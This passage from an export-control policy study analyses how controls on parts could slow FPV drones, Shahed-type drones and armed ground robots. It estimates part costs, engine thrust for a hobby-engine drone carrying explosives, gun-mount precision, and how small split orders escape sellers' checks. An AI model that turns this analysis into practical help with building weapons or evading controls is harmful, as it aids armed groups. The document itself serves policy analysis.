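The study's defence savings, up to about $1.1 billion a year, come from 79 cases, while the $9.3 billion in costs comes from the extra strictness of the whole American system. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether the controls were worth their cost. Neither figure includes the benefit of the controls that CoCom members applied jointly, which may have been the largest part of the total.

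For machine tools, the best evidence points away from the controls as the main cause of American decline. Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008), in *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, studied four industries for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Defense Department. For machine tools they used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and the distance $d$ between them. In its simplest form,

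$$\text{trade} = k\,\frac{Y_1Y_2}{d},$$

where $k$ is a constant that analysts estimate from the data. If controls were to blame, one would expect American exports to fall furthest below the prediction in countries that needed a licence, such as China.

Van Atta and colleagues concluded from more than a decade of data that American machine-tool makers had lost ground because they had become less competitive. In the 1980s the makers had chosen to concentrate on the American car industry, which then changed, and to leave other customers to foreign companies. Makers of the most advanced machines, especially for aerospace, were the exceptions. Stricter American licensing was leading them to move product development abroad and was holding back their sales to China. The American armed forces most needed these companies' machines.

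Van Atta and colleagues warned against reading too much into the lack of proof. A customer rarely explains why it chose another supplier, and a company's gradual exclusion from new markets may not show up in trade figures until it is hard to reverse. They described the best economic studies, including one by J. David Richardson in 1991, as "sizing up" the problem without giving definitive estimates.

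The best-known example of damage from export controls, the American satellite industry, calls for caution. Merton blames export rules introduced in 1999 for a fall in the American share of the commercial satellite market from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Those figures start four years before the rules, so some of the fall may have preceded them. Van Atta and colleagues found no compelling case that stricter American controls explained the lost share, and thought stronger foreign competitors and the industry's normal ups and downs were a better explanation.

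### Estimating the delay from the bearing grinders

Of all the measures of success, delay is the easiest to estimate with a few dates. As in the choice of what to control, the buyer's quickest way round sets the limit. Let $L$, $P$ and $R$ be the years in which leakage, domestic production and a redesigned weapon would each meet the buyer's needs. Leakage here includes licences that the controlling government grants itself. If $F$ is the year in which free trade would have supplied enough, the delay is

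$$D = \min(L, P, R) - F.$$

The bearing grinders that the United States withheld from the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1972 are a reasonable test of how much the controls achieved. In a 1982 report, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, the CIA judged that a few grinders, American or foreign, would have made all the high-quality bearings that Soviet missile designers needed. It also judged that Soviet grinders could probably have made them over a long period if factories had discarded an abnormally large share of the output.

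| Route | Assumption | Year with enough bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade ($F$) | American grinders arrive in 1961, and the factory needs two years to install them and train its staff | 1963 |
| Leakage ($L$) | Too few Western grinders arrive before the 1972 licences, and the factory then needs the same two years | 1974 |
| Domestic production ($P$) | Soviet grinders take ten years from 1961 to produce enough good bearings | 1971 |
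| Redesign ($R$) | Gyroscopes that spin on a film of gas, which some American missiles already used, are not ready until the mid-1970s | 1975 |

Domestic production comes earliest, so the estimated delay is $1971 - 1963 = 8$ years. The ten years for Soviet grinders and the redesign date are guesses. If Soviet grinders had never produced enough good bearings, the delay would have been 11 years.

The Swiss grinders that helped to justify the 1972 licences could make the delay much shorter. If enough of them had arrived in 1965, the factory would have been ready in 1967 and the delay would have been four years. The estimate therefore depends more on the date and size of the Swiss deliveries than on anything else in the table.

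Even an accurate estimate for the bearings would not give the delay to the missile. A missile is ready only when its last part is ready. If everything except the bearings would have been finished in year $O$, the control delays the missile by

$$\max(1971, O) - \max(1963, O).$$

The eight-year delay in bearings held up the missile for three years if the rest of the guidance system was ready in 1968, and not at all if it was ready in 1973. The later date is quite possible, because the CIA reported in 1982 that the marked improvement in Soviet accuracy had come with the latest generation of missiles. The control could therefore have delayed the weapon by at most as long as it delayed the part.

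## Working through three kinds of autonomous weapon

A control can hold back one weapon but not another, and its effect also depends on the buyer. The buyer may be a state at war that has its own factories, engineers and friendly suppliers, or an armed group with money, a workshop and a few skilled people. Suppose such a group wants 1,000 FPV drones, 100 long-range drones and 20 armed robots in a year.

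### An FPV drone that recognises its target

Ukraine produces FPV drones on the largest documented scale. *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian think tank, cites a deputy defence minister's figure of up to 200,000 a month. Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, reports that only a small percentage of the tactical drones in the war could lock on to a target by themselves. Auterion, an American software company, planned to ship 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine that year, enough for about 1.4 percent of the 2.4 million drones Ukraine would produce in a year at that maximum rate.

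A ten-inch FPV drone from the Ukrainian company BlueBird Tech costs about $360, according to *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026). LB.ua (2026) reports that Ukrainian suppliers to the state must submit the maker and cost of each component for an expert check. Those lists are not public, so the prices below come from different sellers and dates. One is from MEPSking's *How Much Does An FPV Drone Cost?*, a vendor's guide for hobbyists.

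| Part | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | $20 | Cheapest in the range given by MEPSking |
| Flight controller and speed controllers | $70 | Chinese set sold in Ukraine, from Tollast |
| Four motors | $80 | Assumed, at $20 each |
| Battery | $110 | Middle of the range for Ukrainian packs, from Snake Island Institute |
| Camera, radio, video transmitter, propellers | $60 | Assumed |
| Onboard computer | $135 | Middle of the price range for an Orange Pi 5 |
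| **Total** | **$475** | |

Without the computer the parts cost $340, which is close to BlueBird's price if that price includes a battery.

The thermal sensor best meets the selection tests, but it is missing from the table because only drones that fly at night need it. Ukrainian companies design their own thermal cameras but import the sensors and lenses. By some estimates, about 90 percent of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine are Chinese. *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026) quotes a camera maker who puts European output at 600,000 sensors a year and Ukraine's need at 4 million. If China stopped selling, Europe's entire output could meet 15 percent of that need.

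Resolution is a poor threshold for thermal sensors. The Kurbas-256, a widely used Ukrainian camera, has a resolution of 256 by 192 pixels. Experts put good military quality at 640 by 512 or more, nearly seven times as many pixels. A limit at that level would miss the Kurbas, while one low enough to include it would also cover cameras for firefighters and building inspectors. Frame rate is a better threshold. The Wassenaar list already exempts most uncooled thermal cameras that produce no more than nine images a second. At that rate, a drone diving at 30 metres a second travels 3.3 m between images, compared with 1 m at 30 images a second. A slow camera could find a parked truck but would struggle to follow a moving one.

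Leaks would show up in prices before wreckage, because an FPV drone destroys most of its parts. Snake Island Institute reports that high-end infrared modules in the United States rose from $400–500 to more than $1,500. If the price in a restricted country fell back towards the price elsewhere, officials could infer that supply was getting through. The drone in the table costs $925 with a $450 module and $1,975 with a $1,500 module. A new sensor plant would take perhaps three years, though this figure is an assumption. Until then, the buyer would fly fewer drones at night and as many as before by day.

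The onboard computer is the part specific to autonomy, and no threshold can separate it from civilian goods. A small published detection network needs roughly 9 billion arithmetic operations to process one picture of 640 by 640 pixels, or 0.09 trillion operations a second at ten pictures a second. The neural-network section of an Orange Pi 5 board's chip is rated at 6 trillion operations a second, and many phones exceed that. Even if the software ran at a tenth of the chip's rated speed, the board would have more than six times the capacity it needed. A limit that covered the board would therefore also cover most new phones.

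If one board became scarce, engineers would have to adapt their software to another. That might take two months, which is also an assumption, and the buyer could use existing stock in the meantime. The 2022 chip shortage gives an idea of the extra cost. Carnegie Mellon University's *Bill of Materials*, the budget of a student drone project, lists a Raspberry Pi 4 at $191, against about $50 for the boards in recent Russian drones. At the table's other prices, a drone with a $50 board costs $390, so a control that reproduced that shortage would add about $140, or 36 percent.

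A wider cut-off of Chinese parts would hurt a state more. Oleksandr Yakovenko of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries told Kullab that a manufacturer using only Western parts might pay up to 60 percent more and lose a similar share of its output. With a fixed budget, a 60 percent price rise alone would reduce output by 37.5 percent ($1 - 1/1.6$), so his estimate implies that some parts would also be unavailable at any price. Tollast's interviewees made a similar point about magnets, and one expert expected them to cost ten times as much from outside China.

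Delays also raise costs. BlueBird's co-founder told Koval that parts can take six months to arrive and that manufacturers borrow at 2 to 7 percent a month. At those rates, three more months would add 6 to 23 percent to the cost of anything the company had paid for in advance.

States can respond by moving production home. Vyriy, another Ukrainian company, bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 percent from Ukrainian makers, although these makers still import magnets and battery cells. In customs data, China's direct share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell from nearly 90 percent in early 2024 to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026, but this overstates the change because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely Chinese. Russian buyers have gone further and bought a Chinese factory that made 100,000 motors a month,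 while Yakovenko was negotiating for its whole output.

An armed group needs none of this. Its 1,000 drones would take 4,000 motors, a third of 1 percent of that one factory's yearly output, and it could order them from hobby shops. Euromaidan Press (2024) describes Escadrone, a Ukrainian workshop that cut the cost of a seven-inch drone from $500 to $284. Most of its engineers were 21 or 22, and only one had an engineering degree. Parts controls would barely affect such a workshop. The armed group's weak point is recognition software. Tollast attributes the scarcity of self-targeting drones to the difficulty of training computer vision, and a group without specialists would have to rely on published models, which recognise ordinary trucks and people but not a particular army's vehicles.

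### A long-range one-way attack drone

Estimates of what a Shahed-type drone costs vary widely. Iran first asked Russia for $375,000 per drone and settled on $193,000 each for an order of 6,000, according to Militarnyi. Those prices included technology and profit, so they are a poor guide to the cost of parts. The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* gives a projected cost of $48,800 once Russia made nearly everything itself. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* lists outside estimates from $20,000 to $80,000, and Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K* reports that Russia's unit cost has fallen to about $70,000. Phenomenal World (2026) found that none of the public estimates appeared to rest on a breakdown of an Iranian-made drone's components. Ukraine's FP-1, a comparable long-range drone, costs $55,000 to $70,000, according to razomua.media's *Cost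 as a Strategic Tool*, so $70,000 is a reasonable figure to use.

CSIS has traced how each part of the drone changed. Every price in the table except the total is an assumption.

| Part | Iranian-made, 2022 | Later Russian versions | Assumed price now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Iranian copy of a German design | Chinese copies of the same design | $10,000 |
| Body | Fibreglass, carbon fibre, honeycomb | Often foam between carbon-fibre layers | $10,000 |
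| Satellite navigation | Iranian, four antenna elements | Russian or Chinese, up to 16 elements | $15,000 |
| Flight controller | Iranian, eight circuit layers | Russian, four layers | $5,000 |
| Warhead | Iranian, 54 kg | Russian, about 50 to 100 kg | $10,000 |
| Radio, modem, camera, small computer | None | Mostly Chinese, with a Raspberry Pi | $5,000 |
| Labour, fuel, overheads | | | $15,000 |
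| **Total** | | | **$70,000** |

A much smaller drone also has a low-priced body. Mukhina (2026), in *About $150 for airframe, about $875 for finished glider*, reports that BlueBird sells a fixed-wing drone either as a bare airframe or complete, and that the airframe accounts for 17 percent of the complete drone's price.

Current output is uncertain. The 2024 rate of about 590 a month looks out of date, since Ukraine's sanctions commissioner has counted about 5,700 drones fired at Kyiv and its region alone in six months. Some of those were probably decoys, but the count also leaves out drones fired at other cities. The calculation below assumes 3,000 a month.

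The engine best meets the selection tests. Few companies make it, but they are willing to supply it. Frontelligence, in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, identifies Beijing MicroPilot as one of them. Its MD550 engine is almost identical to the German Limbach L550 and was on sale from 2013. Jet versions use engines from another Chinese company, Telefly. China's 16 kW limit separates these engines from those of small civilian drones, but not from those of paragliders and light aircraft.

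Investigators have a good chance of detecting leaks because an engine is a large lump of metal that often survives a crash. Ukraine records every component that it recovers from jet-powered Shaheds, including serial numbers, according to NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). Serial numbers can reveal more than the age of a part. If a maker numbers its engines in order and investigators recover $k$ of them at random, the highest number $m$ gives an estimate of how many the maker has produced:

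$$\hat{N} = m\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) - 1.$$

Twenty engines with a highest serial number of 1,900 would suggest a production run of about 1,994. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War. The method fails if the maker skips numbers or Russian workers grind them off, though ground-off numbers would be a sign that somebody was hiding the source.

Russia has already replaced this engine once. A Ukrainian officer reported in 2023 that the Russian-built drones had MicroPilot engines, so the switch took at most about 16 months from the first Iranian deliveries. But Russia had a supplier who was ready to sell. If China refused to sell, Russia would have to make engines itself.

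Suppose that Russia holds three months of stock, or 9,000 engines, and that its factories make 500 engines in the first month after the refusal and add 250 to their output each month, reaching 3,000 in the eleventh. Over those eleven months they would make 19,250 engines. With the stock, Russia would have 28,250 of the 33,000 engines it needed, so it would lose 4,750 drones, or 14 percent of planned output. All of the loss would come after the stock ran out in the fifth month. If brokers smuggled in 500 engines a month, a sixth of what Russia needed, there would be no shortfall. A control that was five-sixths effective would therefore use up Russia's stock without reducing drone output. If smuggled engines cost twice as much, each drone that used one would cost $10,000, or 14 percent, more.

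The engine has nothing to do with how the drone chooses a target. The earliest Gerans flew to fixed coordinates. CSIS found that later ones carried cameras and Chinese mesh radios, which pass signals from drone to drone so that an operator in Russia can steer over long distances. One of the cameras has a laser rangefinder and built-in computer vision. An export control on the engine would reduce the number of all these versions, and would be as effective against the early ones without cameras as against the later ones.

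Armed groups get this weapon in a different way. Iran supplied it to Houthi fighters in Yemen, who used it against Saudi Arabia in 2019, three years before Russia had it. In its half of the study with Hayes, Conflict Armament Research describes a Japanese component that its investigators found in a Shahed in Ukraine in 2023. The component came from the same production batch as components that United Nations experts had found in Houthi drones, and the manufacturer had sent that batch to a Hong Kong company in 2017. Iran's purchasing network served both Russia and the Houthis, so a control on parts would restrict the Houthis only if it restricted Iran.

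An engine control would affect a group without a sponsor much more. The group could buy model-aircraft engines, such as a Chinese one that produces 4.05 kW. If the propeller turns 70 percent of that into useful work and the drone flies at 120 km/h, the thrust is about 85 N. With seven newtons of lift for each newton of drag, that is enough to hold up about 61 kg, with no power left for climbing. A Shahed weighs 200 kg. A practical drone might weigh 40 kg and carry 10 kg of explosive. While the control lasted, it could limit the group to a warhead about a fifth as heavy as a Shahed's, but 100 larger engines would be a small order for a smuggler.

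### An armed ground robot

Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, though some carry weapons. The Ukrainian defence ministry planned to supply about 15,000 ground robots in 2025. Nine of the 30 manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute polled make armed ones. Ukrainian workshops build the tracked or wheeled chassis and the armour, but import high-torque motors and durable radios.

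All of the prices in this list are assumptions, chosen to suit a small wheeled robot with a machine gun.

| Part | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| Chassis and armour | $3,000 |
| Drive motors and gearboxes | $2,000 |
| Batteries | $1,500 |
| Radio and driving cameras | $1,500 |
| Powered gun mount with thermal camera | $10,000 |
| Onboard computer | $250 |
| **Total, without the gun** | **$18,250** |

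The gun is a military item under every export-control system, but armies and most armed groups already have machine guns. Among the civilian parts, the precision gears in the powered mount come closest to meeting the selection tests. Any looseness in these gears throws off the aim. To land shots within 25 cm of the aiming point at 300 m, the mount must hold its angle to about 0.05 degrees, or 3 arcminutes. A good strain-wave gear has around one arcminute of looseness, which shifts the shot by 9 cm at that distance. An ordinary gearbox with 15 arcminutes would shift it by up to 1.3 m, and the gun would have to be no more than 57 m from the target to keep shots within 25 cm.

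Japanese and Chinese companies make the better gears. A precision threshold in arcminutes would be easy to write, but industrial robot arms need the same precision, so the threshold would not distinguish gears for gun mounts from gears for welding robots. Investigators would get few wrecks to examine, though a gear is solid enough to keep its markings.

A state could also redesign the mount quickly, in an assumed six months. It could use springs to press the teeth of ordinary gears together and take up the looseness, or a large motor to turn the mount directly without gears. If the state smuggled gears instead, and each mount needed two at $500, a 72 percent mark-up like the one Chinese exporters charged Russia would add $720 to the robot's cost, or 4 percent.

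Legged robots are a simpler option for an armed group. In 2023 the Chinese company Unitree launched a robot dog, the Go2, at $1,600. It carries around 7 kg, enough for a rifle and a light mount, and the buyer has to build only the mount. In May 2024 the Chinese army displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. Controls on joint motors or gears do not stop a group that can buy the finished robot from a shop. The manufacturer has more influence, because it writes the robot's software and can refuse service. Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other companies pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but the pledge does not bind their customers.

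Autonomy is harder on the ground than in the air because a ground robot has to tell tall grass from a ditch, while a flying drone meets few obstacles. Hills and trees also block a ground robot's radio signal, so its users have a strong reason to let it drive itself. A control on durable radios, which Ukrainian makers import, would strengthen that reason. The limiting factor is the driving software. China's export entry on ground platforms is so far the nearest thing to a control on that software, though its limits suit civilian robots better than weapons.

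### Controlling the machines instead of the parts

Governments could restrict the machines that make engines, gears and sensors. This would not affect an armed group, which buys finished parts. It would affect a state that tried to make its own parts, though how much depends on which parts.

Machine-tool controls work poorly against piston engines. The engines' moving parts fit together with gaps of tens of micrometres, while the limits on short five-axis machines start at around one micrometre, so a factory can make Shahed engines on machines that need no licence. It also needs very few machines, as the Soviet bearing industry did. If grinding a crankshaft takes one hour and a grinder runs 4,000 hours a year, nine grinders can finish 36,000 crankshafts a year. Officials would have to stop nearly every suitable grinder in the world from reaching one country.

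Machines that make drone motors are no better a target for export controls. Motor-G, the largest Ukrainian maker, took a year and a half to reach mass production and still imports winding and testing machines, largely from China. A hobbyist can make one motor, but the chief executive of Unusual Machines, an American drone company, told Tollast that the difficulty lay in making 10,000 identical ones cheaply and testing them reliably. Winding machines help make motors consistent, but factories that make motors for fans and tools use the same kind.

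Strain-wave gears have thin, flexible teeth that need precise cutting and grinding, so existing export controls on machine tools may cover some of the equipment used to make them. But China already has the machines and a growing gear industry.

The case for controlling machines is strongest for thermal sensors. A manufacturer deposits a heat-sensitive film on a chip and seals it in a vacuum, using semiconductor equipment that few countries export, so the restrictions that limit Russia's chip production also limit its production of thermal sensors. Here too, Russia can buy the finished part from China, so controlling the machines works only if China also restricts the part.

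A factory can keep using the machines it already has, so a government that feared a war next year would gain more from controlling engines than from controlling equipment for making sensors. Controlling that equipment would be more useful for keeping a rival dependent on imports for ten years.

### Slowing the airframe and slowing the autonomy

Controls on motors, engines and batteries reduce the number of weapons whether or not they are autonomous. If a motor shortage cut Ukraine's 2.4 million FPV drones a year by 10 percent, and 1.4 percent of the drones still had guidance kits, the country would lose about 3,300 drones with kits and 236,700 without them.

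A sensible buyer would not make the cuts evenly, however. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 20 percent of the time and one with onboard guidance hits 60 percent of the time. At the prices in the FPV table, a hit costs $1,700 with the piloted drone and $792 with the guided one. If a control raised the price of everything except the computer by 60 percent, those costs would rise to $2,720 and $1,132, and the saving from guidance would grow from $908 to $1,588 per hit. Making airframes scarce therefore gives the buyer more reason to put a computer on each one.

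Controls on the computer make guidance less attractive, but they have to be very strong to stop armies from buying it. With the same hit rates, guidance remains worth buying until the computer costs $680, five times its present price. If the piloted drone's hit rate were 40 percent, the break-even price would be only $170, and a modest shortage would be enough to reach it. Jamming lowers the piloted drone's hit rate, so a control on computers is weakest on the battlefields where armies most want autonomy. The same calculation applies to software that selects the target, because it can run on the same board.

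### What analysts propose

Many analysts who studied drone parts in 2025 and 2026 worried more about Western access to them than about denying them to others. The Snake Island Institute wants allies to invest in batteries, magnets and optics and to open their stockpiles to Ukraine. It also points to a Ukrainian tax rule that exempts finished components from duty and value-added tax but taxes magnets and other inputs, which makes it cheaper to import a motor than to build one. Tollast recommends coordinated production and joint innovation among allies, and designs between Ukraine's cheap drones and the costly standard models that Western armies favour.

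This approach is hard to scale. Tollast and a drone specialist estimated that Ukraine and NATO's announced purchases could require 576 tonnes of permanent magnets a year by 2027, about 29 percent of expected European output in 2025, and carmakers want the same magnets. Even European governments that want to stop buying Chinese parts have had to allow exceptions. Ukraine reportedly obtained an EU exemption to buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026).

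This work matters for export controls because a coalition that cannot make a part without China cannot deny it to anyone. Ukrainian manufacturers also suffer from controls that China applies. In the Snake Island Institute poll, 40 percent of them reported delays in deliveries from China. One company had seen almost no delay itself, but said colleagues in the market claimed they had to queue at some production lines because of large Russian orders.

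CSIS draws a different lesson from the Geran, that the advantage goes to whoever can keep changing a weapon after it enters combat. Frequent changes are a serious problem for any control that lists parts. Three versions of a Chinese anti-jamming antenna appeared on Gerans between January and June 2025. At that rate, about ten would appear in the two years it takes several governments to agree on a new control-list entry.

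Hayes, a British export-control specialist, wrote the policy half of the study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies and offers the most developed proposal for controls. He doubts that governments should expand the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement whose members restrict missiles and large drones. The regime already covers any complete drone with a range of 300 km or more, but very few of the components in Shaheds meet its criteria for control. Its members, including Russia, decide by consensus. Hayes also considers small hobby drones and their parts too common for ordinary export controls.

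He proposes an end-use control instead. A company would need a licence for any item, listed or not, if it knew or had reason to suspect, or the government had told it, that the buyer would use the item for a prohibited purpose. The rule would begin with goods for drones, and governments could extend it to other weapons later. It would add to the present rules, which in Britain and the EU deal mainly with weapons of mass destruction and military users in embargoed countries. The study also calls for distributors to take more responsibility, since investigators have traced many diverted parts to a few large ones.

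This approach avoids several problems that the three weapons pose for a control list, because it needs no threshold for a computer and can cover a robot dog as easily as a motor. It also closes a gap that Hayes found in British law. One entry restricts aircraft and drone parts only for Iran, so companies that never sell there often do not record which of their products it covers. A customer can then resell the parts to Iran and plausibly claim not to have known they were restricted.

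American experience is a reason for caution about rules that depend on what a seller knows. The United States already requires a licence to export any American item, listed or not, if the exporter knows it is for certain drones in 22 countries. Yet 48 percent of the components that investigators documented in Iranian drones carried the marks of American-owned companies. Some were counterfeit, and others were diverted long after they left the manufacturer. The rule has little effect when the seller doesn't know the item is for a drone. "Reason to suspect" is also hard to prove against a distributor that fills thousands of small orders.

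Hayes notes that thorough checks are unattractive to companies that sell small quantities of cheap parts to many buyers. If a check costs $100 and the seller earns 20 percent on each sale, an order has to exceed $500 to be worth checking. An armed group could buy the motors for its 1,000 drones in 160 orders of 25 motors, at $500 an order, and no order would be worth checking. A state that needed 100,000 motors a month would have to either place orders large enough to attract attention or buy the factory.

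Hayes himself raises two further objections. The EU would find it harder than Britain to adopt such a rule, and no version would cover parts made outside the participating countries. The second objection is more serious for these weapons, because China makes the Geran's engines, most of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine and one of the boards that can recognise a target.
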